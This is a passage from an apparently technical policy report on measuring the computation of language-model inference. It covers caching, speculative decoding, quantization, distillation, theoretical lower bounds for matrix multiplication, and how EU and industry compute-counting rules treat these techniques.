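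1. the quantization format and numerical precision
2. the attention kernel
3. the chip model
4. the remaining factors, such as batch size, prefill or decode, and how the model is split across chips

Software versions can matter too. Moving from version 11.8 of NVIDIA's CUDA software to 12.1 changed a model's internal vectors by 1% to 5%.

The inspector does not need the same chip, because Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA chips. In a test on a Qwen3-4B attention block at 4,000 tokens, the program matched all 71 million numbers compared. The operator would have to record the five items above, including the batch size for every forward pass. The study covers only NVIDIA chips, and the program handles only dense models, though repeated vLLM runs of several mixture-of-experts models also matched one another.

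### The cost of reproducible kernels

Batch-invariant kernels produce the same bits at any batch size because they add each request's numbers in a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab used the simplest method, one kernel configuration for every input, and its matrix multiplication ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Cankaya cites that figure as the loss of throughput, but the complete system slowed down more. With Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, a 38% loss of throughput. Thinking Machines Lab had done little to optimise the system. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

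The *DeepSeek-V4* technical report (2026) describes the overhead of the model's batch-invariant kernels as minimal overall and negligible for decoding. DeepSeek wrote two attention kernels that add in the same order. One uses a single core per sequence, and the other uses several so that fewer cores are idle. DeepSeek's matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual method in most major cases. These results probably differ from Thinking Machines Lab's because of how much engineering went into the kernels. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels require new implementations and slow down every request, including those that do not need reproducible answers.

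Using the same kernel for every batch size can also increase hardware FLOPs. If the kernel always works on blocks of 256 rows and only 32 requests are decoding, seven-eighths of the multiplication is on padding. A normal library would switch to a smaller block.

Batch size is one of several things that vary on a busy server. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, also compared the results of processing long prompts whole or in pieces, processing tokens in prefill or in decode, and computing prefixes afresh or taking them from the cache. With vLLM's default settings and Llama-3.1-8B, results with and without prefix caching were bit-for-bit identical in only 3 of 14 comparisons. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, all 14 matched. With Gemma3-4B, none of the reproducible modes in vLLM or SGLang, another inference engine, matched in every comparison. Qin and colleagues then built an engine, Vosti,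 whose results matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It decoded 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than the default modes.

Small numerical differences often leave the text unchanged. Zhang loaded a stored KV cache and got the same 24 tokens as from a fresh prefill, even though the next-token logits differed by up to 0.02. Compressing the cache to 8 bits had a larger effect. In a single test, only 16 of 32 tokens matched, but the text stayed fluent and on topic.

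### Speculative decoding on real chips

The proof that speculative decoding keeps the target model's probabilities assumes exact arithmetic. Real chips round, and checking several tokens in one pass can change the order of addition and therefore the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks highest.

*Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) measured how often speculative decoding changes the output of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, using greedy decoding and n-gram lookup as the drafter. With four drafted tokens per pass, 60% of 150 answers differed from ordinary decoding within 128 tokens. Repeating ordinary decoding changed none of 60 answers. But running four prompts together without drafting changed 69% of answers, so speculative decoding changed answers no more often than ordinary batching did.

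The outputs first differed only where the two highest logits were nearly equal. The gap between them was never more than 0.375 at those positions, compared with a median of 3.12 over all positions, and in 39% of cases it was exactly zero.

The changed texts do not seem worse. Speculative decoding altered the wording of 60 answers to multiple-choice science questions. In the 52 cases where both versions named an option, they named the same one. Khan and R also compared both methods with a more precise 32-bit version of the model. Ordinary decoding chose a different token than that version did at 34 of 5,380 positions, and the speculative check did so at 24.

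Recovering the exact text of ordinary decoding took a lot of computation. Khan and R had the model fall back to one-token passes at near-ties, but this helped little unless the model also recomputed the cached keys and values for the answer so far. The most efficient version that restored every answer needed 3.55 passes per token, compared with one for ordinary decoding.

Making every pass five tokens wide and filling unused positions with dummy tokens worked better. Answers with and without drafting then agreed on all 100 prompts, and drafting reduced the passes per output token from 1 to 0.75. However, at five positions per pass, the model processed 3.75 token positions per output token, so this reproducibility requires extra FLOPs. The answers still differed from those produced by one-token decoding on 66 of the 100 prompts.

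Ma and colleagues found something similar with larger models. For models without a recurrent state, output generated with n-gram drafting diverged from the output of ordinary decoding no earlier than two ordinary runs diverged from each other. Ordinary decoding would therefore also have failed a test for identical tokens.

A bug can also change the output of speculative decoding. Two of the models that Ma and colleagues tested have a recurrent state, which the software must update after each check. The n-gram code did so only after the first check, and the output became incoherent within a few words. After the researchers fixed the bug, the text diverged from ordinary decoding no earlier than it did with another drafting method.

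*SpecPilot* (2026) warns that testing for identical output rejects sound systems and that testing only task accuracy misses faulty ones, so it checks each token statistically against a standard system. At the first token where the standard speculative system differed from ordinary decoding, one system's choice was at most 1.26 times as likely as the other's. Checking drafts in lower precision can change the chosen token even when the alternatives are not close in probability, so a system that does this no longer preserves the target model's probabilities.

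### Quantized models on hard problems

Quantization changes the logits more than the order of addition does. Khan and R gave quantized versions of Qwen3-0.6B the same text as the original model and compared their choices of next token. With 8-bit weights, the choice was the same at 98.4% of positions, close to the 99.1% for the original model when it processed the same text in a single pass. With 4-bit weights it was the same at 80.9%, and with 3-bit weights at 21.6%. They used the simplest rounding method on a very small model, so these figures are probably worse than an operator would see. Still, if even a few per cent of choices differ, a long answer will soon diverge from the original model's.

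Task scores change much less, especially at 8 bits. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares 8-bit and 16-bit versions of its models on seven benchmarks. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 89.6 in 8 bits and 89.5 in 16. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, scored within 0.7 points of its 16-bit version on every benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.2 points on average, mostly in programming and on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 32 paired comparisons in which the 8-bit version scored higher 17 times and lower 15, with an average difference close to zero.

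At 4 bits the results depend on the rounding method and the size of the model. Here are the scores that Lian and colleagues measured on the 2025 AIME with weight-only quantization, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | Qwen3-4B, 3 bits | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4 bits | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 76.7 | 76.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Round to nearest | 50.0 | – | 83.3 | – |
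| AWQ | 80.0 | 20.0 | 83.3 | 73.3 |
| GPTQ | 73.3 | 63.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| HQQ | 70.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| ParoQuant | 80.0 | 43.3 | – | – |

The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and most of the differences at 4 bits mean little. But the drop from 76.7 to 50.0 is eight problems, and several of the 3-bit losses are larger. The smaller model also lost 2 to 12 points at 4 bits on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while the larger one stayed within a few points of its original score.

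Rounding the activations as well reduces accuracy somewhat further. *GAAC* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3.8-27B on the 2024 AIME. With 4-bit weights, the model scored 80.0% with 16-bit activations and 76.7% with 8-bit ones. With 3-bit weights, the scores were 56.7% and 50.8%.

Further training can recover much of the loss from quantization. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combined 4-bit quantization with distillation, using the original model as the teacher. The quantized model kept a median of more than 99% of the original's score over 35 benchmarks, though a median can hide larger losses on the hardest tests. Lian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with 3-bit rounding in place, which raised its average to 68%, from 65% for the best version without such training. The original averaged 73%.

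A model's behaviour can also change even when its score stays about the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested coding agents on competition problems and found no statistically significant drop in score from 4-bit weights. But a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had mostly solved problems at the first attempt, relied much more on running and correcting its code after quantization. That takes more model calls, and so more FLOPs.

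### Distilled models on hard problems

A distilled student is a different model, so it can match the teacher's success rate on a task but not its exact outputs. On hard problems, whether it matches that rate depends heavily on the student's size, as Boizard and colleagues' scores on open-ended mathematics showed.

A student may also do well on moderately hard problems and badly on harder ones. Lotfi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small student of DeepSeek's R1 model, scored 85.6% on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. It scored only 21.7% on 120 harder problems from AIME, according to *PhaseQuant* (2026).

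Such small students lose much of their accuracy under aggressive quantization. With 4-bit weights, activations and cache, the same student's AIME score fell to 10.0%. With 3-bit weights alone, its MATH-500 score fell to 47.0% and its reasoning became 4.5 times as long. Combining distillation with very low precision may therefore reduce accuracy and also lose much of the expected saving in FLOPs.

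### Which standard to require

Comparing the computation needed for "the same output" requires a standard of sameness, and neither the strictest nor the loosest standard works well. Requiring identical bits means fixing the chip, the software, the number format, the split across chips and, without special kernels, the batch size. Fixing all of these still does not determine the FLOP count. Vosti, for example, gives the same bits whether it computes a long prefix or finds it in the cache.

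If models count as equivalent when they succeed equally often, operators are free to choose between methods, but the computations can be very different. Boizard and colleagues' two student models with similar programming scores differed about tenfold in inference FLOPs. Whether two models seem equivalent also depends on who picks the test. With its weights rounded to the nearest 4-bit value, Qwen3-4B averaged 65.3 on three general benchmarks, slightly more than the original's 63.7, but solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with the original's 23.

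## Does a task have an amount of computation of its own?

A single request to a language model has no intrinsic amount of computation. Mathematicians can prove that some problems require a minimum amount of arithmetic whatever the method, but a request is usually one question, and a machine that has stored the answer can return it with almost no arithmetic. Model FLOPs come closest to an intrinsic count because they don't change with caching or drafting, but they still depend on the choice of model and text.

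### One request, six hardware counts

Suppose Llama-3-8B answers a 2,000-token prompt with 500 tokens. Leaving attention aside, the chips' work on the weights could come to any of these totals:

| How the operator serves the request | Token positions processed | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| No KV cache at all | 1,124,750 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Ordinary decoding for a lone user on an H100, counting padding | 33,984 | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ |
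| Speculative decoding, prompt not cached | about 2,810 | 4.5 × 10¹³ |
| Ordinary decoding, prompt not cached | 2,499 | 4.0 × 10¹³ |
| Speculative decoding, 1,984 prompt tokens cached | about 830 | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| Ordinary decoding, 1,984 prompt tokens cached | 515 | 8.2 × 10¹² |

The rows with speculative decoding assume five drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 0.8, and exclude the draft model's FLOPs. All six runs could return the same text, yet the largest total is about 2,200 times the smallest. Without the first row, the largest is still 66 times the smallest.

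Hardware FLOPs therefore measure one run on one serving stack. An operator needs that figure to decide how many chips to buy. It is a poor measure of the request itself, because the same request may take more FLOPs a few minutes later, when its cache has expired.

### Fixing the model and the text

The model FLOPs are 4.0 × 10¹³ in all six cases, because the formula charges each token once.

But a user who wants a bug fixed has specified neither the model nor the text. Models that fix it about equally well can differ tenfold in computation, as Boizard and colleagues' student models did, depending on their size and how long they reason.

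The count also depends on how the developers built the model. Each transformer layer adds its result to the vectors it receives, so a layer whose output weights are all zero changes nothing. Adding 32 such layers to Llama-3-8B would nearly double its model FLOPs without changing any of its answers. The formula therefore counts the operations in one particular way of computing the answer. It also assumes that the chips multiply matrices by the ordinary method, although other methods use fewer operations.

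### The fewest operations for a matrix product

Running time is a property of an algorithm on a particular machine. Even the number of steps depends on the machine, because a designer can make each step do more. Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers, are an example. By a standard theorem, a Turing machine with a larger alphabet can do the same job in a fraction of the steps, apart from those spent reading the input, because it handles several symbols at once.

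A lower bound for a problem is a proof that every method of solving it, including those nobody has found yet, needs at least a certain number of operations.

Matrix multiplication is the best-studied example, and it makes up most of a language model's computation. To multiply a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) by one with rows (e, f) and (g, h), the ordinary method needs eight multiplications, two for each entry of the product. The top right entry, for example, is af + bh. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. Two of its seven products are a(f − h) and (a + b)h, which add up to af + bh, and each is also used in another entry. Reusing products in this way saves one multiplication, but the method takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four.

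The same trick works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can be split into quarters repeatedly until, after 12 rounds, only single numbers remain. The number of multiplications falls from 8¹², or 69 billion, to 7¹², or 14 billion. With additions included, the total falls from 137 billion operations to 97 billion. Llama-3-8B does a multiplication of this size whenever it applies one of its 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrices to 4,096 tokens. Decode for one user multiplies the matrix by a single vector, so the trick saves nothing there.

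Mathematicians describe such methods by an exponent. If the work for n × n matrices grows like n³, as in the ordinary method, the exponent is 3. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, traces how the best known exponent came down:

| Year | Method | Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary method | 3 | 8 × |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 | 7 × |
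| 1987 | Strassen's laser method | 2.479 | 5.57 × |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 | 5.19 × |
| August 2026 | Refined laser method | 2.371177 | 5.17 × |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 4.76 × |

After 1990, more than three decades of work changed only the third decimal place of the best known bound on the matrix multiplication exponent. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, took the last of these small steps, from 2.371339. OpenAI's method uses polynomial multiplication, which takes unusually few multiplications, in place of the object that earlier work had refined. One can multiply two polynomials with a and b coefficients by evaluating both at a + b − 1 points, multiplying the pairs of values and reconstructing the product from the results. This requires multiplying only a + b −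 1 pairs of values, whereas multiplying every pair of coefficients directly takes a × b multiplications. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, gave a version of the proof that works for every number system with the usual four operations.

The product has n² entries, so the exponent cannot be below 2, and until recently the best lower bounds on the work were only multiples of n², such as 2.5n². On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the argument. Any faster method would make it possible to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, but a separate proof shows that those networks cannot become that small. The paper also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications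 or divisions for each size n, not counting additions.

OpenAI proved a similar result for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. Since the 1960s, the standard method has taken about N log N operations for N numbers. According to *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), the minimum is close to N times the square root of log N, again with a matching lower bound.

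So minimum amounts of computation do exist, but the known lower bound for matrix multiplication is little help in estimating the FLOPs of a particular forward pass. At n = 4,096 the lower bound is 67 million multiplications. Strassen's method uses about 200 times as many, and the true minimum could lie anywhere in between. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proof of the upper bound is non-constructive and gives "no competitive finite matrix size", so it doesn't narrow the gap.

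The minimum computation for one token would also depend on how many other users' tokens were in the same batch. Amanov and colleagues' results for non-square matrices imply that multiplying an n × n matrix by a batch of up to √n vectors has an exponent of 2, the same as for one vector. For very large n, the minimum computation per token would therefore fall as the batch grew.

The theorem also concerns two arbitrary matrices, while a model's weights stay the same for months, so an operator has time to look for shortcuts in them. And a lower bound on matrix multiplication doesn't apply to a method that answers users' questions without multiplying matrices.

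### Problems with no fastest program

Some problems that a computer can solve have no fastest program, and so no running time of their own. Manuel Blum's 1967 speedup theorem shows that for any chosen speedup, such as halving the number of steps or reducing it to its logarithm, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that achieves at least that speedup on all but finitely many inputs. The new program can be improved in the same way, and so on without end. The theorem also holds for memory and other measures of computational resources.

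The improvements have to stop on any single input, since no program takes fewer than zero steps. Each new program may be faster only from some later input onward.

Blum constructed his problems for the proof, and they don't resemble anything people ask of a language model. Other problems do have a best program. The theorem rules out a general rule assigning every task a minimum amount of computation, but it gives no reason to think that translating a letter has no minimum.

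### Stored answers

The minimum computation needed to answer a single question is always zero floating-point operations, because some program already contains the answer and only has to print it. This minimum is therefore useless as a measure of the task's computation. It is zero even for open problems. Nobody knows whether P equals NP, but either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" gives the right answer.

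Complexity theorists avoid this by asking for one program that handles inputs of every length, which a table can't do. Even at a fixed length of 2,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, too many to store. But people send some prompts much more often than others, and an operator could easily store answers to the thousand most common questions.

A system can also store part of a calculation instead of the whole answer, as prefix caching does. Training is preprocessing on an enormous scale, since the weights hold the results of arithmetic that the developer did before anyone asked a question. The FLOPs that remain when the question arrives therefore depend on how much of the work somebody did beforehand, and they could nearly always have done more.

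### Logical depth

One reply is to include the length of the stored material in the measure. Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* describes logical depth, which is roughly the number of steps it takes to compute an object from a concise description. He devised it to explain what distinguishes a living thing or a fossil from a crystal or a random mess.

For the exact definition, write the object as a string of bits, x, and imagine a monkey typing random bits as a program for a simple universal computer, one that can run any program. Let P(x) be the probability that the program's output is x, and Pₜ(x) the probability that it produces x within t steps. Then x is t deep with b bits of confidence if

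Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ.

With b = 20, programs taking t steps or fewer account for less than a millionth of the probability of getting x.

A program that prints the second million digits of π from a stored copy has to contain them, which takes about 3.3 million bits. A program that calculates them might need a few thousand. The monkey is vastly more likely to type the shorter program, so the print program hardly affects the ratio, however fast it runs. The digits are deep if every short program for them is slow, which Bennett notes nobody has proved. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because the print program is fast and about as short as any other.

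In the discussion after Bennett's talk, someone asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever a user presses H. Bennett replied that this causes no problem if the operating system counts as part of the program, but if it counts as part of the computer, the computer is no longer simple. By the same reasoning, a KV cache or a set of trained weights is part of the program and has to be accounted for.

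Logical depth solves the problem of stored answers when the answer is long and has a short description, but most answers from a language model don't meet both conditions. A 500-token answer takes at most about 8,500 bits to print, while the weights of Llama-3-8B take up 128 billion. Unless the answer has a much shorter description, printing it is the most plausible way to produce it, and its depth is close to zero. Bennett says the definition becomes reasonably robust only for strings longer than a few thousand bits. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number below 1,000, which takes only about 10 bits however long the model had to reason.

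Depth is also a very imprecise measure of the number of operations. Bennett shows that depth on different computers agrees only to within a polynomial, and gives the example of a machine that needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t. In that example, a task that takes 10¹³ steps on one machine could take about 10²⁶ on the other.

Depth can also depend heavily on the confidence level, b. *On the rate of decrease in logical depth* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2017) uses a closely related version of depth, the fewest steps taken by any program that outputs x and is within b bits of its own shortest description. The paper proves that for some strings, changing b by 1 changes the depth enormously, and that the largest such change grows faster than any computable function as the strings get longer. There is also no general procedure for calculating depth itself.

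Logical depth is a property of the finished object, regardless of how it was made. Bennett's example is an old rock, which is shallow if a computer could quickly simulate its long, uneventful history. He contrasts logical depth with thermodynamic depth, which does depend on the object's history.

### Counting everything that contributed

There is a proposal in AI policy that counts history. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for closing off the development of superintelligent AI, partly through limits on computation, including one of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on inference. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define what such limits would count:

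- The **compute causal graph** of an output contains every digital computation whose result, if it had been different, could have changed the output. It covers inference, training and the preparation of data. If some of the input came from another AI model, the graph includes that model's computations too, and it goes back in this way until it reaches a point where a human significantly changed the input. When in doubt, one assumes that a computation had an influence.
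- **Training Compute** is the total in the graph of a trained network.
- **Output Compute** is the total in the graph of an output, including the Training Compute of every network involved.

The prefill for a reused prefix clearly counts toward Output Compute. It is in the graph because different keys and values could have led to a different answer, even if the server computed them earlier for another user. For a single question about a shared document, Output Compute is the same whether the server loads the document's keys and values from its cache or processes the document again.

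Caching does affect the Output Compute of an agent's job. Suppose a coding agent calls the model twice with no human in between, and the cache expires after the first call. The first prefill influenced the first reply, which is now part of the second prompt. The second prefill repeats most of that work and influences the second reply, so both prefills count. With a longer-lived cache, the repeated work would have been done and counted only once. Output Compute therefore still depends partly on how much memory the operator sets aside for the cache.

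Suppose the draft model proposes five tokens, and the target model accepts the first two and replaces the third with one of its own. In the speculative decoding procedure that Leviathan and colleagues describe, the target model processes six positions. Three of them produce the probabilities that decide the three new tokens. The other three come after the rejected token and don't affect the output, so they are not part of the graph. The target model therefore contributes three positions to Output Compute for three new tokens, the same as its model FLOPs.

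Whether the draft model's computation counts toward the task depends on how the software picks tokens. With random sampling, a different guess from the draft model might have been accepted and changed the output, so both drafting and the draft model's training count. Under greedy decoding, the output is always the target model's first choice, so drafting affects only the speed and neither counts.

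That holds for exact arithmetic. On real chips, drafting can change greedy answers through rounding, so the rule about doubtful cases would put the draft model back in the graph. Rounding also depends on the batch size, which depends on when other users' answers end, so a strict reading of the definition could put their requests in the graph of one's own answer too. To prevent this, a regulator would have to exclude influences through rounding, which Aguirre's definitions do not do.

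A distilled model's Training Compute explicitly includes the training of both the student and the teacher. In the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher, the student's Training Compute is slightly more than the teacher's and about 11 times the compute used for its own pre-training. A developer therefore can't get under a limit on Training Compute by distilling a model that exceeds it.

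It is least clear where to stop counting earlier computation. If a developer trains ten students and keeps one, the other nine don't count if a person chose which to keep. If software chose, they do count under the general definition, because a different result for any of them could have changed the choice. The count for the same arithmetic can therefore differ tenfold depending on whether a person or software chose. Text from the web raises the same problem, since other models generated some of it and people then edited it to varying degrees. The appendix doesn't specify how large a change has to be to count as significant.

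### Charging training to each answer

Output Compute includes all of the model's training compute in the total for every answer. Training a model of Llama-3-8B's size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, 18 billion times as many as processing the 2,000-token prompt and generating the 500-token answer. Serving that request without a KV cache would raise its Output Compute by only one part in 40 million. Output Compute therefore barely changes with the techniques that change hardware FLOPs so much, or with the length of the answer, whether it is one line or a book.

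Adding these totals across answers also counts the training repeatedly. A thousand answers would have a combined Output Compute of 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, although the developer trained the model only once. Dividing the training among a trillion answers instead would add 7.2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs to each, less than 2% of the inference in the example. But nobody knows the number of answers until the model goes out of service, and each new user would lower the figure for all earlier answers. Counting shared work once for a whole set of answers avoids both problems, but it gives a total for the set, not for any one task.

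Aguirre describes the Inference Compute Rate, a measure of inference speed, in two ways that don't always agree. One is the rate at which Output Compute changes from one output to the next. The other is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. They match if each output builds on all the earlier ones. But if two unrelated users get answers of the same length from the same model, the two Output Computes are equal, so the first description gives a rate of zero even though the chips did the full work for both. For a model running at a steady rate, Aguirre approximates the measure by the total speed of the computer cluster, so in practice this part of the causal definition is a chip-time estimate.

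### The case for an intrinsic count and the case against

Here is how the four candidates treat the same three cases:

| Count | Reused prefix | Rejected draft tokens | Distilled student | Who could work it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware FLOPs | Left out | Included | Student's own passes | The operator |
| Model FLOPs | Included | Left out | Student's own passes | Anyone who knows the model and the full text |
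| Least computation by any method | No effect | No effect | No effect | Mathematicians, for a few problems |
| Output Compute | Included | Partly included | Student's passes and the training of both models | Someone with records of every model involved |

The case that a task has its own amount of computation is much stronger than it was a year ago. Matrix multiplication, the central operation of inference, now has a known exponent, which no chip or serving stack can improve on. Aaronson had expected that proving any exponent above 2 would be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP.

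There is also evidence that difficulty lies partly in the text. Leviathan and colleagues observed that some tokens are much easier to predict than others. In English-to-German translation, they found that even a table that guesses each token from the one before it had an acceptance rate of about 0.2. Guessing the accepted tokens requires no neural network, whatever hardware the operator uses. A count of a task's computation could therefore include only its hard tokens.

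However, the table of token pairs stores the results of earlier work, since somebody had to compile it from a large amount of text. A bigger table would make more tokens easy, so the share of hard tokens depends on what the operator has prepared, just as the computation a question needs depends on whether its answer is already stored. Easy tokens also save no FLOPs in speculative decoding, because the target model still processes every token it outputs.

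The proven minimums apply to exactly specified problems and cover inputs of every size. A bank that multiplies ever larger matrices cannot avoid the exponent of 9/4, whatever it buys. A request to summarise a contract has one input, many acceptable outputs and no agreed point where preparation ends and the task begins. For such requests, the case against a task having its own amount of computation is stronger, and any FLOP figure must be given with the model, the text and a rule for counting earlier work.

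## How do existing rules on counting computation treat these techniques?

Government rules so far concern the computation used to train a model. Officials writing them had to decide whether to count repeated work, discarded work, low-precision work and work done by other models. Caching, speculative decoding, quantization and distillation raise much the same questions at inference. Industry and outside researchers have answered some of them differently.

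### Three sets of rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to count these FLOPs. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

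A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOPs helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. For that one, providers count only the computation that directly updates the model's weights. For the higher threshold they count, as a general rule, everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 2026, still gives 10²³ as the lower figure. (It dates the guidelines to 2026 instead of July 2025, apparently by mistake.)

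The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published the industry's own proposal in a 2024 brief, *Measuring Training Compute*. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) criticised both that brief and an early draft of the Commission's guidelines in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They argue that if the count is narrow, developers will arrange their work so that much of it isn't counted.

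The table shows where the three stand. Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision operations | Count in full | Count in full | No stated principle |
| Recomputation to save memory | Leave out | May leave out | Count |
| Discarded versions of a model | Leave out | May leave out if they only taught researchers something | Count |
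| Discarded synthetic data | Not mentioned | Count, unless the data is public | Count |
| Training of a teacher model | Not mentioned | May leave out | Count, unless the teacher was already openly available |
| Accuracy required | Approximations may change the total by up to 5% | Within 30% | Reasonable, documented estimates |

### Number formats

The Frontier Model Forum counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one because it believes a model's capabilities depend mainly on the total number of operations. It acknowledges that the chips' workload may differ between the two. The Commission has the same rule but gives no reason for it.

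The Forum's brief explicitly covers integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The EU rules are less clear about integers. The AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations, and the European Commission tells providers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision". US state laws, such as California's SB 53 of 2025, count "integer or floating-point operations", so switching to integers does not lower the count.

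The number format can still distort a chip-time estimate, which the European Commission allows as an alternative to a formula. A developer who trained on B200s in 8 bits but entered the 16-bit peak would report half the operations actually performed. In its draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the Commission told providers to average peak speeds if they had used the same chips with different number formats. The final text mentions averaging only for different types of hardware.

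### Recomputation to save memory

The Frontier Model Forum leaves out recomputation, which can add a third to the arithmetic of training, because the extra operations only recreate information that could have stayed in memory and don't make the model more capable. The Commission lists it among the things that providers "need not" include, again without giving a reason.

Casper and colleagues would count all the computation a developer used, whether or not the final model needed it in theory. Their example is multiplications by zero, which are common in some training methods. Chips still carry out these multiplications, and the methods that produce them often improve the model.

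Recomputation seems a poor place for a developer to hide anything, though, since it repeats operations already in the count. The better argument for including it is that records of how long the chips were busy cover all the arithmetic, and an auditor would need more information to subtract the repeats.

### Discarded work

Developers often train several versions of a model and drop most of them. The Frontier Model Forum does not count the dropped versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them.

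For synthetic data, by contrast, the European Commission counts the computation used to generate discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to get those 10. The same reasoning seems to apply to a developer who trains ten versions of a model and keeps the best, but the annex does not discuss that case.

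However, providers may leave out computation that helped only "through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research or failed experiments with synthetic data. The count then depends on whether researchers or software made the choice, as it does with Aguirre's Output Compute. Casper and colleagues would include discarded branches, but they admit that nobody can cleanly assign a company's basic research to one model.

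Providers may also leave out the computation behind publicly accessible synthetic data, since they may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer might therefore publish its own synthetic data just before training on it to avoid counting that computation. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, but suggest that regulators might still count resources the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. The Commission's annex has no such exception for recent releases.

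### Teacher models

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and a student with 2 × 10²⁴. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the student's total includes the compute the teacher used to generate text for it but not the teacher's training, so the student probably stays below 10²⁵. If the teacher's training counted too, the student's total would be at least 2.2 × 10²⁵.

Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek produced partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the computation used to train R1, and Casper and colleagues do not say how much that was. A full count would also have to avoid counting the base model's training twice, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model.

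They also say the Commission's draft supported counting teacher models, but the draft's section on counting never mentions teachers or distillation. It does include synthetic data and the training of smaller models that a developer combines into a larger one. The final guidelines explicitly exclude the training of teacher models.

The Commission does not explain the exclusion, but there is a reasonable case for it. If the count is meant to indicate capability, including the teacher's training can greatly overstate what the student can do. The count for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student would include all the computation behind R1, yet the student solved only about a fifth of a set of AIME problems. A developer may also not know how much computation went into another company's teacher. But leaving the teacher out understates the computation behind a strong student, and it gives developers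 a reason to distil just to stay under the threshold.

The EU has a partial remedy for that. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But someone has to evaluate the student model first, and a compute threshold is meant to trigger that evaluation.

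Quantized models fall under a different rule, in which the European Commission counts the computation used to train any existing weights that a developer builds on. A 4-bit copy of a model would therefore presumably keep the original's full total. Someone who quantizes another company's model would not normally become its provider, though, because that requires a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines do not settle how to count a student that starts from some of its teacher's weights. The rule on existing weights would include the teacher's training compute, while the exception for distillation would leave it out.

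### Inference within the training count

The EU's training count already includes some inference, because generating synthetic data is inference. The European Commission asks for "the forward passes used to generate the data" to be counted, but does not say how to count them on a real serving stack.

If the 100 samples in the annex's example were each a 500-token answer to the same 2,000-token prompt, a server that caches the prompt would process about 52,000 tokens, while one that reprocesses it for every sample would process about 250,000. The annex lets providers leave out recomputation "of activations to save memory", and keys and values are intermediate results of much the same kind, so a provider could argue for the lower figure. It is also unclear whether a draft token rejected during speculative decoding counts as "discarded data".

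These ambiguities usually have little effect on a training total. Generating text for phi-4 took a quarter as much computation as pre-training. Even in that case, if speculative decoding increased the computation for generating text by 63%, the sum of the two would rise by only about 13%, well within the 30% that the Commission allows.

### Thresholds that leave out use

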